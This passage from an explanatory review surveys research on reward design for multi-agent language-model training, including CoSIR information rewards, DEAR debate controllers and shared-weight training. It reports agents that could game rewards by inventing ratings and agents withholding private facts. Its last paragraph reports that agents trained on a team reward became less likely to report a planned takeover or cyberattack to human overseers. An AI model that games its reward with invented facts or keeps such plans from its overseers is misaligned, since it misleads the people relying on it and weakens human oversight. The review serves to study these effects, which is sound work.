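| Cumulative | That score and X's own later scores | 0.27 |
| Influence-aware | That score and both agents' average scores in later turns | 0.47 |

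Only the influence-aware reward, which is a mixed reward, gives X credit for Y's improvement. The other two are absolute individual rewards. Park and colleagues don't report a comparison of the three, which would have directly tested individual against mixed rewards.

They use a simple game to argue that agents should train together. In the first of two turns, each agent either offers a rough idea, which is right 45% of the time, or works alone and is right 60% of the time. If both offer ideas, both are certain to be right in the second turn. Otherwise, their best option is to work alone again. Over the two turns, each agent can expect 1.45 right answers if both offer ideas first, compared with 1.2 if both work alone.

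If X trains with a fixed partner that offers ideas only 30% of the time, offering an idea yields only 1.17 right answers on average, so X learns to work alone. If both agents learn at the same time, the theory predicts that they will settle on collaborating, even though each earns rewards only for its own answers. But if rough ideas were right only 30% of the time, the agents would settle on working alone, although collaborating would still be better for both (1.3 right answers against 1.2). Extra rewards for collaborating could help in that case.

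Park and colleagues therefore added four bonuses, each of which becomes a penalty when things go the other way.

| Bonus | An agent gains when | It loses when |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | It corrects its answer and most others were already right | It gives up a right answer that most others shared |
| α₀ | It corrects its answer although most others were wrong | It gives up a right answer when most others were wrong |
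| β₁ | Its own answer was right and the majority then becomes right | Its own answer was right and the majority then becomes wrong |
| β₀ | Its own answer was wrong but the majority then becomes right | Its own answer was wrong and the majority then becomes wrong |

The bonus α₁ had the clearest effect. With it, the share of cases in which agents gave up a right answer that most others also held fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. Agents did not correct wrong answers more often. For α₀, Park and colleagues report a 2.6% improvement, but the proportions they publish show none.

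The results for β₁ and β₀ are harder to interpret because two columns in the published table seem to be switched. By Park and colleagues' definitions, β₁ made little difference. With β₀, majorities changed less often in both directions, and the net loss in the cases it targets shrank by about 12%. The 17.2% improvement they attribute to β₀ comes from cases where the agent's own answer was right.

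All the bonuses together raised accuracy only modestly, so most of the benefit came from the basic training. Agents that had trained on the questions about statements also did better at discussing math. Three of them went from 67.7% to 72.0% over three turns, while untrained agents fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. In a separate check, models trained this way were no better than untrained ones at answering alone, so they had apparently learned to use the discussion. They may partly have learned to follow the verifier, because each agent could see the verifier's score for every answer.

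Imitating good discussions worked less well than rewards did. Park and colleagues trained a model to copy the best 1,280 of 12,800 discussions, and its accuracy after three turns fell by 11 points.

The training in these experiments taught agents to use each other's reasoning. It could not teach them to pass on private facts, because every agent saw the whole question.

### Paying for what the listeners learn

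*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* describes CoSIR, a method from October 2026 that rewards agents for passing on private facts. A program creates a table that rates four options on five attributes, such as safety, with each rating −1, 0 or +1. The option with the highest total is the right answer. The program divides some of the ratings among two to four agents, who discuss the options and then choose one privately.

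In 45% of the tasks, the ratings form a hidden profile, in which the right option ranks first only if the agents pool every private rating.

The program also calculates how likely each option is to be the best, given what an agent knows. It considers every way of filling in the missing ratings that leaves a single winner, and counts how often each option wins. The team's surprisal is then

$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P_i(\text{right option})$$

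where $P_i$ is the probability based on agent *i*'s information. Surprisal is high when the agents' information makes the right option look unlikely. A message is worth the amount by which it lowers this total.

Suppose X, Y and Z are choosing among four suppliers, and only X knows that supplier A has a good safety rating. Learning this would raise the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for both Y and Z.

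| | Surprisal before | Surprisal after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Z | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Total | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

X's message is worth two bits. If Y already knew the rating, the message would be worth one bit, and if Z also knew the rating, the message would be worth nothing. In training, listeners miss 30% of ordinary messages, so the program multiplies the value by 0.7. It also subtracts 0.01 for each rating, which leaves X with 1.39.

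This is the same logarithmic score that Hanson's rule uses, but CoSIR applies it to what each listener knows instead of to a public estimate. X therefore gains nothing by withholding its information until a colleague has spoken and then taking credit for a better estimate. CoSIR's reward resembles a negative *c* in the reward formula, because X earns more when the others become more likely to be right.

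An agent could try to earn this reward by inventing a rating that favors the right option. To prevent this, the program gives credit only for true ratings that the agent has seen or heard from a colleague, and it deducts an extra 0.04 for invented ones. A true rating can temporarily make the right option look worse, but the agent never loses more than the 0.01 deduction for sharing it.

Agents also earn rewards for asking questions. The program scores a question by how much a truthful reply would lower the team's surprisal, up to two bits. If Y asks about A's safety before X mentions it, the question is worth two bits, provided X will have another turn to speak. Y earns the reward whether or not X replies, but X loses 0.1 on each turn that it leaves an answerable question unanswered.

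CoSIR rewards agents for using information by scoring their private choices. Each agent's reward is the probability, given what it knows, that its chosen option is best, plus the share of the options' totals that it adds up correctly. If its choice has a 50% chance of being best and three of its four totals are right, it receives 0.5 + 0.75, or 1.25. An agent can still receive a high reward for a wrong choice if its evidence supported that choice.

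### Information rewards against a team reward

The researchers trained three small models with CoSIR, and also trained the same models in the same games with a reward only for the team's final result. They then tested both versions on seven kinds of collaborative task that the models had not trained on, each scored from 0 to 100. The table shows the total gains across all seven.

| Model | Team result only | CoSIR |
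|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +11.1 | +31.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.7 | +24.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.1 | +27.9 |

CoSIR's gains are worthwhile but modest, averaging 3.5 to 4.6 points per task. On Li and colleagues' hidden profiles, Qwen3-8B rose from 64% to 75% with CoSIR and to 67% with the team reward. Gemma scored about the same with both, at 40% and 41%.

These results don't show that the team reward did worse because the agents shared it, since the two methods also score messages differently. With CoSIR, the program scores up to 16 possible messages at each turn, so training can compare alternatives at the same point in the discussion. The team reward gives one score to a whole discussion, which makes it much harder to tell which messages helped. A fairer test would continue the discussion from each possible message and reward that message based on the team's result.

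After training with CoSIR, the agents shared more of their private facts in the hidden profiles. The proportion they mentioned rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B, and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma. In one task, a team had to choose a warehouse after a storm. Before training, two agents never mentioned their private facts, and the team picked a warehouse that had lost half its roof. After training, both agents gave their facts in the first round, and the team chose correctly.

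However, sharing more facts can't fully explain the higher scores. Before training, Qwen3-4B mentioned far fewer private facts than Qwen3-8B but chose correctly just as often.

Withholding also remained common by another measure. GPT-5-mini, used to identify failures in the discussions, flagged withholding in 18.5% of them before training and 18.7% afterwards. It flagged fewer agents for ignoring their colleagues, down from 26.3% to 22.8%, and fewer for going ahead without asking for clarification they needed. The measures can disagree because one counts facts and the other classifies whole discussions, so an agent that mentions two of its four facts instead of one may still count as withholding.

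CoSIR's biggest limitation is that it needs a complete table of facts and a known right answer. A company choosing a real supplier can't calculate how much a contract clause should change Y's mind, so developers have to train models on artificial tables and hope that the habits carry over. The seven tests suggest that the habits do carry over to some extent, at least in small models.

### A shared reward that reduces herding

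Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, used a shared reward to make agents less likely to copy a wrong majority. Their method, DEAR, trains two small controllers and leaves the debating language models unchanged. One controller decides whose answers each agent will see in the next round, and the other adjusts the randomness in each agent's writing. Both controllers receive the same reward when the group's final answer is right.

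The controllers respond to how similar the agents' answers and reasoning are. In one physics problem, only one of three agents was right at first. In the next round, the controller hid the others' answers from that agent but let the other two read everything. The agent that was right kept its answer, and the others eventually adopted it.

The table shows how often an agent in the minority switched to the majority's answer in groups of three Qwen3-8B agents.

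| Test | From right to wrong, ordinary debate | From right to wrong, DEAR | From wrong to right, ordinary debate | From wrong to right, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

DEAR reduced harmful copying while making agents more likely to adopt right answers. Its effect on accuracy ranged from half a point on GSM8K, where groups were already right 93.5% of the time, to 12 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

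Like Hung and Plott's experiment with people, this result contradicts the idea that a shared reward must lead to herding. But DEAR's debaters never received the reward themselves, and Wu and colleagues didn't test controllers with individual rewards. Their experiment shows what a system can learn from a shared reward, but not whether debaters with a shared reward would copy less than debaters with individual ones.

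Developers can also train such a filter on how messages change each listener's answer. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward the filter when a message turns the listener's answer from wrong to right and penalize it equally when the opposite happens. Accuracy was 1.2 to 2.7 points higher than when every agent read everything, but results varied by about that much between runs.

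### When all the agents are one model

Developers often use one set of weights for all the agents. CoSIR trains models this way, and so do Zarov and colleagues. X, Y and Z are then copies of the same model that differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. After each attempt, training adjusts the weights roughly in proportion to

$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})\, g_i$$

where $R_i - \bar{R}$ is the agent's reward minus the average, and $g_i$ is the adjustment that would make agent *i*'s own words more likely. If the agents have separate weights, each receives only its own part of this sum. If they share weights, the whole sum changes one model, so an "individual" reward for X also changes how Y and Z behave.

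However, sharing weights doesn't turn an individual reward into a team reward. Suppose X's message helps Y, but only Y is rewarded for Y's answer. Y's success makes the model more likely to answer as Y did, but no more likely to send messages like X's. To encourage those messages, X's reward has to rise when Y succeeds.

Agents that share weights can still be rivals. If a relative reward lets one agent win by hiding a fact from another, training makes the shared model more likely to hide facts. In the next task, the second agent may hide facts from the first.

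Park and colleagues avoid this mixing by giving each agent its own set of extra weights, less than 0.2% of the size of the underlying model, so an individual reward trains only the agent that earned it.

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared shared weights with separate weights for each role. Every role received the same team reward, so only the weights differed. In one set-up, three voters solved a math problem and another agent chose the final answer. The table shows the best accuracy during training.

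| Model size (parameters) | Team with shared weights | Team with separate weights for each role | One agent trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28.3% | 28.5% | 31.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.5% | 50.9% | 49.9% |
| 4 billion | 59.4% | 68.2% | 66.6% |

Shared weights did worse partly because the training formula averages over the words in each output, so a word in a 100-word verdict counts 50 times as much as a word in a 5,000-word solution. The agent that makes the final choice writes little, but it can have an outsized influence on the shared weights, which slows down learning to solve problems. When the researchers corrected this imbalance, the shared model learned as fast and did as well as the separate ones, though it also declined after its peak, as they did.

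### The same models with different rewards

Zeng and colleagues also ran a small test with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewarding each voter for its own answer instead of the team's. With either reward, the voters ended up less accurate than a model trained alone. Late in training, the gap grew larger with the team reward, which also reinforces a voter's wrong answer whenever the team is right.

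This is close to the comparison a designer would want, but it doesn't test information sharing, because all the voters saw the same problem and couldn't send each other messages. The researchers also trained each version only once.

In Ben-Gal and Tong's teams of nine, accuracy was 5.5 points higher with a difference reward than with a shared one, although the uncertainty range for that gain was almost zero to 20 points. In their teams of three, a hybrid reward did no better than either the difference reward or the shared one.

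*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also favors crediting each agent for its contribution. It reports an average score of 32.6 for a method based on the Shapley value, compared with 30.8 for the best team-training method without such credit. The methods may differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

How developers divide credit among agents can matter even when the team's total reward stays the same. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), agents could learn to cooperate or fail to, depending on which agent received credit for intermediate steps.

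Mixing rewards is not a simple solution. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* warns that one part of a mixed reward can outweigh another, and that individual rewards can lead agents to concentrate on the parts of a task they can already solve. An agent might then keep improving its own answer while another agent waits for information it needs.

Zarov and colleagues found that a plain team reward can still teach useful cooperation. Over 200 training steps, their simulated firms' average score on tasks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Agents offered each other more help, and the share of tasks in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The researchers did not train the same firms on individual rewards, which might have produced a similar improvement.

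The agents did not become equally open with people outside the firm. In safety tests, they almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but as training went on they became less likely to report a planned takeover or cyberattack to human overseers. In a third scenario, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because the training never rewarded it, but they have not tested this.
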